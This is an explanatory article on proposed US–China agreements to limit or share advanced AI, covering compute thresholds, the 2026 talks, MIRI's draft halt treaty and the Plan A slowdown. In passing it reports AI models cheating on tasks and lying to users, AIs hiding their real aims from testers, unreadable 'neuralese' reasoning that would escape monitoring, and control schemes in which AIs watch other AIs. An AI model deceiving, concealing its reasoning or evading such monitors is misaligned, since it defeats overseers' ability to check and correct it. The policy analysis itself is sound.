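# International agreements between rival governments to restrain or share advanced AI development

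## What such agreements would limit, and where US–China talks stand

Governments that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) could agree to develop it more slowly, to share it, or to let each other see what they are doing. Most proposals for such agreements concern the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. No agreement between the two countries limits AI development today, but they began official talks on AI in 2026, and their presidents met three times that year.

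Much of the interest in an agreement comes from the prospect of superintelligence, AI that does not yet exist and would far surpass the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Some researchers expect it to arrive through an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems do AI research and each generation helps build a better one sooner. They worry that people would lose control of such systems, and about what the first state to command them could do to the others.

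Fear of advanced AI does not by itself give a government reason to stop developing it, because a rival may overtake a state that holds back alone. If one government halts its largest projects while the other carries on, the other catches up and pulls ahead. An intelligence explosion could then turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. President Donald Trump resisted calls to slow AI development for a similar reason, that slowing would help China catch up, according to *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. A country that is a year ahead can still spend a few months on caution and stay in front, provided it knows how long its lead is. An agreement would allow more caution by making each side's restraint depend on the other's. This works only with verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps its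 word.

### Why computing capacity is the usual thing to limit

To train a model, a developer feeds an enormous quantity of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and corrects those numbers little by little so that the network's predictions improve. The work takes compute: chips, the data centers that house them, and electricity. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations in it, each of which is one FLOP. For the main phase of training a language model, a simple estimate comes close:

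C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor is six because each token takes about two operations per parameter on the forward pass through the network and about four on the backward pass, which calculates corrections to the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N includes only those.

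For example, Meta reports that it trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta used Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform nearly 10^15 operations a second, though a well-run cluster achieves perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, the run takes about ten weeks on 16,000 chips. A developer with only 1,000 would need three years, and the model would be obsolete by then. In practice, then, limiting chips also limits training. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100.

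Chips also suit an agreement because so few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, with Google, Amazon and AMD some way behind. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of these designs. It depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply almost all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. China has its own supply chain, in which Huawei designs chips and SMIC makes them, but export restrictions have kept ASML's most advanced machines out of it. Inspectors could start counting the world's advanced chips from the records of a handful of factories, but they could not count AI researchers or copies of a dataset that way.

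Large numbers of chips are hard to hide once they are in use. With cooling and supporting equipment, 100,000 H100s draw around 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use, and developers are now building sites several times larger. Such a site gives off heat and needs substations, transmission lines and cooling plant that satellites can photograph. Smaller sites are much easier to conceal, and a government could spread a project among many of them, though it would run somewhat less efficiently.

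Compute is still only a proxy for what people worry about. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed ceiling becomes looser every year unless someone lowers it. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation) and obtain much of the large model's skill with a fraction of the compute. The formula above also leaves out the compute used to run a model after training. An intelligence explosion would use a great deal of it, because many AI systems would be doing research. A treaty that capped only training runs would therefore not restrict part of the process it was written to prevent. Regulators have still adopted compute thresholds, because a developer can calculate the size of a run before starting it. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic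 risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

### What an agreement can act on, and to what end

Chips and training size are the easiest things to regulate. Governments could cap the number of chips each country makes or installs, require owners to register them, or forbid training runs above a set number of FLOP.

A rule about capability would address the danger more directly. It might forbid models that can design a pathogen or carry out AI research unaided. But developers learn what a model can do by testing it, usually after training, and tests can miss abilities the model has. A ban on certain kinds of research, such as work on automating AI research, would apply earlier, but such research leaves little physical trace beyond the compute it uses. Rules on deployment govern what people do with finished models, such as whether a company may publish one for anyone to download or an army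 may connect one to its weapons. These rules still allow a government to build a very powerful model and keep it for internal use. An agreement can also settle who has access to models and chips, and on what terms.

These agreements can aim for restraint, sharing or transparency. Restraint means that each side gives up something it could otherwise build. Much of the literature discusses pacing, which means developing AI more slowly than one could, through a cap, a schedule or a pause. The strictest proposals would stop work on superintelligence altogether. Sharing lets development continue but changes who gains from it. Under access-sharing, one state lets another use its models, computing capacity or AI-derived income. Transparency requires only that each side disclose certain information or allow inspections. An agreement could provide a little transparency through a hotline for accidents,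 or much more by placing inspectors inside data centers.

The aims can support one another. Transparency lets each government check whether the other is keeping its promise of restraint, and a state that is behind may want a share of the leader's technology before it agrees to stop trying to catch up. But a government can accept transparency and refuse restraint, and people can easily mistake an agreement to talk about AI for an agreement to limit it.

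Commentators have wanted quite different things from the US–China dialogue on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who would seek safety agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, instead wants a crisis-management mechanism in which the two governments would define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and model theft. The Brookings commentary rejects McGuire's goal as an arms control-style negotiation and considers even Triolo's too ambitious for the next phase.

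### Before 2026

The two governments had held an official AI dialogue once before, in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the meeting as a specialized channel for managing risk, whereas China seemed to regard it more as one of several ways to stabilize the whole relationship. Later that year, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. That agreement restricts one use of AI but does not limit how capable the models become. Malay Mail (2026) reported that little further cooperation had followed.

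### Beijing, May 2026

Trump paid a state visit to China from May 13 to 15, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on May 19 Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had had constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments. Some news aggregators have reported that the presidents signed an AI "safety pact" during the visit, but Guo did not mention a pact or any limits.

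Later reports also indicate that the two countries did not sign a safety pact in May. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, which relies on Reuters, describes the May outcome as an agreement to launch talks, with the first still to come. Four months later, on September 3, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called the decision to start a dialogue significant in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), and found it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without one.

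### New York and Washington, September 2026

The talks began in New York on the weekend of September 19 and 20, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. According to an unnamed source cited in ThePrint, American officials feared that China would soon have a model as capable of cyberattacks as Mythos, from the US company Anthropic, and wanted to raise allegations that Chinese firms had distilled American models. Triolo had told Reuters not to expect much from a first meeting beyond some basic terms, such as a definition of a frontier model.

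After the meeting, Bessent announced a proposal for a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He told reporters that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. According to ABC News, Chinese state media reported only that the two men had discussed issues relating to AI. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks and that Beijing did not at first say whether it accepted the proposal.

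China's Commerce Ministry later described the weekend's talks as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Security officials and diplomats had led the US side in 2024, but this time the Treasury led it, and AI shared the agenda with tariffs.

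Xi's state visit to Washington followed from September 23 to 25 and produced the year's most definite written commitments. Each government published its own list of results. AI is the seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The governments would establish a China–US AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral channel of communication for AI incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers the same two points.

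The lists use different terms for AI. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name, so the American list has an SI Dialogue and a channel for SI incidents. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. In American statements from these months, "super intelligence" is best read as AI in general. The two governments have not set up a forum devoted to systems that surpass human beings.

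Neither commitment limits AI development. The dialogue obliges the parties to exchange views, and the channel lets them pass on warnings. The channel was incomplete even as a transparency measure, because the fact sheet did not say what would count as an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other. Xinhua's list does not include a definition of a frontier model, which Triolo had thought possible. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). CBS News judged in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts in the article saw value in working groups that might keep disputes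 from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but it concerns military crises generally, and Xinhua listed it separately from the AI item.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Eight weeks later, on November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

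Trump and Xi met two days after that in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and accounts differ on what they agreed about AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a report from an aggregator, says the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It also says Trump mentioned discussing superintelligence with Xi but did not define the term. In a television interview on November 20, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

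The Chinese record includes neither the guardrails nor the military understanding. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The report places this among Xi's own remarks, not among the points on which the two sides agreed. His statement is broader than Bessent's version because it covers all AI, and vaguer because it isn't tied to a particular decision. Xinhua's longer report in Chinese, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") by Yang and Wang (2026), adds that Trump favored closer cooperation in agricultural products, energy and superintelligence. Given how the White House uses the word "superintelligence", Trump may have just meant AI.

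If Bessent's account is right, the military understanding extends the 2024 nuclear pledge to a much wider class of decisions. It would still be a rule about deployment, and the evidence for it is a remark in an interview. None of the accounts of the Shenzhen talks describes a cap on chips, training or capability, and Trump rejected global regulation of AI during the same visit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The Chinese accounts say the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". They do not indicate whether the plan will cover AI, and they do not mention the dialogue session due that month.

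## The case for a treaty that halts work on superintelligence

Nothing the United States and China agreed in 2026 prevents either from building the most powerful AI it can. Some researchers want both to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, under which the two countries would lead a worldwide halt that could last decades. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for about twenty years.

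The case for a halt starts from the claim in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. Developers do not write a model's goals into it, and nobody can tell from its parameters what it will pursue in situations that training did not cover. Companies already fail to stop their models from cheating on tasks and lying to users. They can correct those models and try again, but a superintelligence might be able to resist correction, in which case developers might not get another chance after the first serious failure.

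If that is right, a slower approach only postpones the disaster unless people first solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals they intend. Advocates of pacing hope to solve it partly by having AI systems do much of the research. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be too dangerous to rely on.

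They also argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. At 10%, though, they would also need to show that a halt is safer than slow, closely supervised development, which might cut the risk to 1% or 2%. A halt would have to reduce the risk further than that, even after allowing for the chance that it collapses. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain doesn't need to make this comparison.

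Waiting until the danger is clearer is risky because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once one exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of others. AI chips also become more widespread every year. One country could not halt the work alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China halt without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next country caught up.

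### The ban and the training limits

In Article I, each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence, which the treaty defines as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows in advance which system would meet that definition, the parties also promise not to allow activities that "materially advance" toward it. Anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without authorization is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose.

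A council would govern the treaty. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, each with a veto. In an emergency, a technical body could change the limits immediately, but the council would have to approve the change within thirty days. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared online as a companion to the book, gave other countries much more say by assigning these powers to an international agency with a fifteen-member council that decided by vote.

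No one could carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit the code, data and estimated size of the run beforehand, use only methods from an approved list, and obtain written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Inspectors from either country could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology.

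Here is how the limits would apply to three runs, using the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D:

| Training run | Size in FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small: 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2 hours | No report or permission |
| Medium: 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^22 | 5 weeks | Advance report, permission from both countries' inspectors |
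| Frontier in 2024: Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | 76 years | Prohibited, at 38 times the limit |

The times are based on Scher and colleagues' assumption that each chip works with 8-bit numbers at half its top speed, or about 10^15 FLOP a second. Sixteen H100s is also the largest cluster an owner could keep without declaring it. A developer could therefore complete the medium run in secret on undeclared chips, though this would break the treaty.

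The draft sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for any further training of existing models. Meta has published Llama 3.1's parameters, so nobody can recall the model. Its users could train it on roughly another 4 billion tokens without permission and on up to about 41 billion with permission, a tiny fraction of the original training data.

Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses. They would rather limit what a model can do, but they use training compute as a proxy. They set the ceiling at a level where they expected models built with 2025 methods to be harmless, and left a margin for better methods. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3 from China at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

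### Chips and research

The training limits are hard to enforce if governments do not know who has the hardware. Article V gives each country 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, register it, and place it in a declared facility under inspection. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, and owners of smaller clusters would move them into shared facilities and use them remotely. Factories could keep making chips if inspectors tracked each one from fabrication to installation, but the council could cap yearly output.

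The deadline looks too short, judging by the authors' own estimates. They consider clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easy to find and those below 100 quite difficult, and the timetable in their appendix doesn't have the smallest covered clusters registered until the second year. A training run on a hidden cluster of 100 H100s would reach the prohibited size in 117 days.

Scher and colleagues would let companies keep running existing models on declared chips because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Models have become far more capable since then. By their reasoning, a treaty that took effect after AI could substantially automate AI research would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, and inspectors would find use much harder to check.

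Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also covers methods for spreading training across many small sites, the design of more efficient AI chips, and advances in manufacturing them. The technical body would classify each topic as controlled (open to monitoring) or prohibited. Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

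To enforce this, governments would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because the top companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They compare the restrictions to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. But nuclear weapons also require scarce materials, while a few people could look for a new approach to AI on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues admit that intelligence agencies might miss such a group.

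### Outsiders, force and the way out

States outside the treaty would find it hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, because members would refuse such sales by default. Members could trade chips with each other under a presumption of approval. Access to hardware is therefore the main incentive to join, and states that still refuse would face sanctions. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, could follow its arrangement for nuclear safeguards, under which it accepts inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

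Article XII sets out what members may do if they have credible evidence that anyone, member or not, is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they would first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military action. The force must be proportionate and end when the threat does, and the attacker may not use it to take territory or change a regime. Other members promise not to retaliate or treat such an attack as aggression.

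That promise would be hardest to keep between the United States and China, the treaty's two leading members. The military precedents that Scher and colleagues cite, in Iraq and Iran, involved states without nuclear weapons. The voting rules add to the difficulty, because inspecting a suspected secret site requires consensus on the council, so either country could veto an inspection on its own soil. Its rival would then have to choose between trust, economic pressure and an attack on a nuclear power, with only its own intelligence to guide it.

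A member could withdraw after twelve months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it would remain exposed to Article XII afterward.

The treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years and broadly agree that their methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The treaty's articles do not make any of these a requirement for lifting the halt. Amendments need consensus on the council, so either leading power could keep the halt in force against the other's wishes, unless the other withdrew.

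### Starting with transparency

The proposal acknowledges that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign such a treaty in 2025, so it outlines four stages for reaching one. In the first, the two governments would issue a joint declaration, renounce the first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. In the second, they would open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centers, and notify each other before major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test inspections only in the third stage, and the full treaty would follow in the fourth.

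The dialogue and incident channel agreed in September 2026 resemble parts of this early work, but the two governments have not agreed to the yearly reports or the notices of training runs. The staged route is also hard to reconcile with the case for urgency, since companies could keep developing more powerful models through at least the first two stages. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises governments against starting with smaller steps, arguing that the situation is already out of hand.

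### The costs its authors concede

A halt would mean forgoing any benefits from the next generations of general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with losses to industry and financial markets and the end of the United States' technological lead. Both countries would face the same limit, so the one that was ahead would give up more.

Inspections could leak secrets, because foreign officials would see training code and data. The draft allows inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites such as military data centers. That protects secrets, but a government that wanted to cheat would have good reason to do it there.

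The authors also concede that a government could abuse the power to track chips and watch researchers. They answer that the present course is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon and someone could control it, and the authors themselves doubt that anyone could. A reader who doubts either point has less reason to accept the surveillance.

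### Would better algorithms defeat the limits?

The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, by a factor of three each year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. If the ability takes C₀ FLOP today, then after t years it takes:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ 3^t

At that rate, an ability that now requires 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the compute used to train Llama 3.1, would fit under the 10^24 ceiling in a little over three years. In seven and a half years, anyone could train a model with that ability without permission. Lowering the thresholds would not help for long, because keeping the same protection would mean cutting the minimum size of the clusters inspectors watch to a third each year. The 16-chip limit would fall below one H100 within three years. Sudden advances would be worse. By one estimate the authors cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute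 needed by a factor of about seven.

This is why the draft restricts research. If the restrictions reduced the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.5, the seven and a half years would become about twenty. No one knows how large the reduction would be, and any remaining progress would still make the limits ineffective eventually. Restricting research therefore answers the objection for a halt of a decade or two, but a much longer halt would need research to stop almost completely.

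Some people want stricter rules on publication for this reason. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, invited online comments on Plan A, its proposal for a verified US–China slowdown. One commenter argued that AI has advanced mainly because researchers freely gave away their discoveries, and that penalties for sharing them would be the most effective way to slow it. One of the plan's authors saw some benefit in this but thought such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another participant pointed out that if inspectors from both countries learned of a very efficient method, both governments could run it in secret. Banning publication might delay such a method, but the two governments would still need a way to trust each other once it existed.

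### What if the halt fails?

Treaties end, and if a halt ended before anyone had solved alignment, the same race could resume. A contributor to the forum thread *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* gives this as the main reason to prefer Plan A, arguing that a ban on all AI progress cannot last for millennia. Under Plan A, researchers would spend years studying AI systems of about human ability before anyone built a stronger one. If a halt collapsed, they would not have had such systems to study.

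Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty may fail, and that leaders might have to either tolerate a suspected covert project or leave the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. They still think the time a treaty would provide is worth having. They say five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and a treaty designed to last decades can end early if the work goes well. Some supporters expect the extra time to help in other ways. In the online discussion of Plan A, one hoped that the great powers would become as friendly over a century as France and Germany have. Another proposed using the time to enhance human intelligence, though a co-author of the plan doubted that most people could benefit within forty years and warned that smarter people might race faster.

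Another approach is to make the race slow to restart. One commenter proposed that governments destroy many of the world's AI chips, along with the most advanced chip factories, the lithography machines inside them and the equipment that makes those machines. The commenter estimated that rebuilding the industry and training cutting-edge models would then take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate a new agreement. Factories are also easier to police than ideas. Scher and colleagues considered a similar measure and agreed that it might delay a breakout, in which a party resumes forbidden development to gain a lead, by a decade or more. They rejected it because they think governments can track chips well enough to keep using existing AI safely. A milder variant from the same discussion would restrict the supply of chips and leave research largely alone, which its proposer thought could gain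 15 to 30 years in many cases.

Plan A, by contrast, lets computing capacity grow during the slowdown. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the world's total would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, an intelligence explosion would be much faster than at the start. The worry about a resumed race therefore applies to both plans. A halt that also reduced the stock of chips would lessen this danger, but the world would learn less about advanced AI in the meantime.

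The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* shares much of MIRI's diagnosis. It expects a continued race to end in human extinction or in a tiny group holding irreversible power. It sets out a shutdown, called Plan S, as one of four alternatives to Plan A. In the online discussion, one co-author called Plan S "a serious proposal" that "might even be better than Plan A", and thought the version that dismantles the chip industry was plausibly as good as Plan A or better.

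The same author's main reservation about dismantling was that a covert project would matter more in a world with few chips. Under Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage because everyone else would have far more. Under a long shutdown, their owners could keep improving their algorithms until they had a decisive lead. The commenter who proposed dismantling replied that spies would probably find such a project, that its chips would wear out in about five years with no replacements, and that even a very capable AI would need factories and robots that others could see and bomb. The AI Futures Project has modeled such cases, and its author did not think the answer was obvious either way.

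## The case for a verified joint slowdown with open research

Plan A would let AI keep improving, but slowly and with the US and Chinese governments watching. The AI Futures Project published the plan on July 9, 2026, in *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

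The AI Futures Project recommends the deal but does not predict that governments will make it; the later events in the scenario are predictions of what the deal would lead to. The authors chose to write a scenario because they think most AI policy proposals stop seeming workable once someone tries to describe, in plausible detail, how they would succeed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario, explains that the American government in it makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and sometimes try to thwart it. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the authors see a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

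The authors prefer these odds to those of the alternatives. Besides an indefinite halt, Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* lists sabotaging China's AI projects (Plan B), spending part of the American lead on safety (Plan C) and racing at full speed (Plan D). The comparison matters only if AI will soon become extremely powerful. In *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, the plan's defenders grant that its policies make sense only if AI can become much smarter than people and AI of roughly human ability can already cause explosive economic growth.

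### The terms and the timetable

In the scenario, after a series of alarming models, the US government concludes that it cannot slow its own companies while China carries on. The president proposes joint regulation, and China accepts, partly because it is losing the race. Large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029. *Plan A*, a list of topics for further research (Larsen, 2026), has development resuming in January 2030, once the governments are confident that they can prevent model theft.

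The two governments first take control of new chips. They order the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and they send inspectors to the factories. Then they trace existing chips through sales records and power use, which the authors estimate would find 98.5% of them. All these chips go into licensed data centers, where each side's auditors use monitoring equipment to see what the other is doing. That equipment still needs a year or two of development.

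In Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) scenario, each country regulates its own companies, without a world regulator, and everyone can verify what the others do. Other states join the "Consortium" and in return receive data centers on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

In the early 2030s, existing companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba train better models up to a capability ceiling. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount, and people everywhere can use the resulting models. The Consortium tries to get most of the improvement from larger training runs and restrains new algorithms, for two reasons. Algorithms leak, so a better one could help a covert project, an AI program hidden from inspectors. Also, today's models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary words, which people can check for signs of deception, but more efficient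 models might reason in neuralese, streams of numbers that nobody can read.

By 2035, the best AIs are as good as top human experts at practically every profession, and the Consortium stops raising the limit on AI capabilities. Companies can still run more copies as they add chips and robots, so the economy changes very fast. Only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Governments hold growth to about one doubling of the economy a year by issuing tradable permits for compute and robots, and they pay the proceeds to citizens.

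The authors chose this level because they think people could control such AIs without fully trusting them. The AIs would work in guarded data centers, watched by AIs from other companies, while testers kept attacking the defenses to find weaknesses. A superintelligence could defeat these measures, and one skeptic in the online discussion thought that millions of AIs as able as the best human minds would too. The authors reply that the AIs could not easily do forbidden research on monitored chips unnoticed.

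During the pause, these AIs work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve it in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could do so in a few years. If they succeed, then around 2040 governments give AIs the final say over a few critical matters, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons, and continue to make ordinary policy themselves. An intelligence explosion follows soon after. Astral Codex Ten says the scenario moves quickly here for the sake of the story, and that governments should wait until 2100 if the AIs advise it. The pause could also continue past 2040 if alignment remained unsolved.

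### Why the authors reject a faster or slower schedule

A country with a lead could slow down alone for a few months. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this would probably be too short, because developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and redo training with a different design. Developers also could not rely on testing to find and fix every fault, because an AI that understood its situation could conceal its real aims until it no longer needed to. Even if they solved these problems while moving fast, a tiny group of people might control the world's only superintelligences for some months.

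A much slower schedule would give the deal more time to collapse. Astral Codex Ten points to the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted decades but expired in 2026, and to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. By the authors' modeling, a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and they want to finish before then. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until a university-sized computer could train a dangerous model, and inspectors could not find every such machine. A long delay would leave people exposed for longer to dangers that advanced AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

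These arguments favor finishing within a decade or two, but they do not show that alignment researchers can finish that quickly. Kokotajlo thinks they probably can if governments carry out Plan A very well, but he does not expect this to happen.

### Making the research public

AI companies keep their best methods secret. Under the proposed "total research transparency," anyone could see nearly all the algorithms, code and experiments of every frontier project.

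*AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, separates research data centers, which develop models, from those that run finished models for customers. The research centers would keep two internal databases. The first would hold the models' weights (the trained values of their parameters), along with some training data and technical settings, and no human could view it directly. The second would hold everything else, including the AIs' written reasoning. Anyone could request material from the second database, and whatever left the site would go into a public archive. Members of the public could also buy computing time at the research centers and run their own experiments on unfinished models. Kokotajlo described the policy to Axios' *First look* as openness about "everything but the model weights", though some training data and technical settings would also be restricted.

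To protect the weights, the research centers could send out only about one megabyte of data a second. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a thief would need decades to copy a model at that rate. But a thief could copy a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, in 12 days. A model would have to be about 630 times as big to take 20 years. Smaller models would therefore depend more on the public archive for protection, because a thief would have to disguise the weights as something harmless.

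The proposal's main reason for publishing so much is that bad regulation is a greater worry than covert projects. Governments would have to decide which abilities are too dangerous and which methods to ban. If the research stayed secret, the only experts who knew the latest facts would work for the companies they were helping governments regulate. Publishing it would let academics, rival companies and courts check each claim that a model was safe. Outsiders could also look for hidden loyalties that a company or government had trained into its AIs.

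Publication would also weaken the incentive to race. A company today might develop neuralese because it fears that a competitor will do so first. If the work were public, the company would lose the ability to monitor its models and gain an advantage that lasted only until others copied it.

The supplement compares four policies and estimates how much of the progress in algorithms would leak under each:

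| Policy | Who could see the research | Share of algorithmic progress leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at a guarded site, with edited reports for the public | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who cannot leave the site or send information out | About 14% |
| Shutdown | No one, because large-scale research has stopped | Not applicable |

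Even under full openness, some progress would not leak, because it consists of large datasets that would stay in-house. Filtered transparency would not prevent most of the leakage, because researchers would still remember the methods when they went home. By these estimates, leakage would be 20 percentage points higher under full openness than under filtered transparency. The estimates are very rough, and the people who made them are not security experts.

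They also warn that a company might avoid safety research that could embarrass it, because it could not hide the results, and that leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the policy. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supports the idea but calls it "a very tall order". The world's most powerful companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The METR writer expects governments will have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors. Publication also can't be reversed, so if the deal collapsed, every country would keep what it had learned.

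### Data centers the other side can destroy

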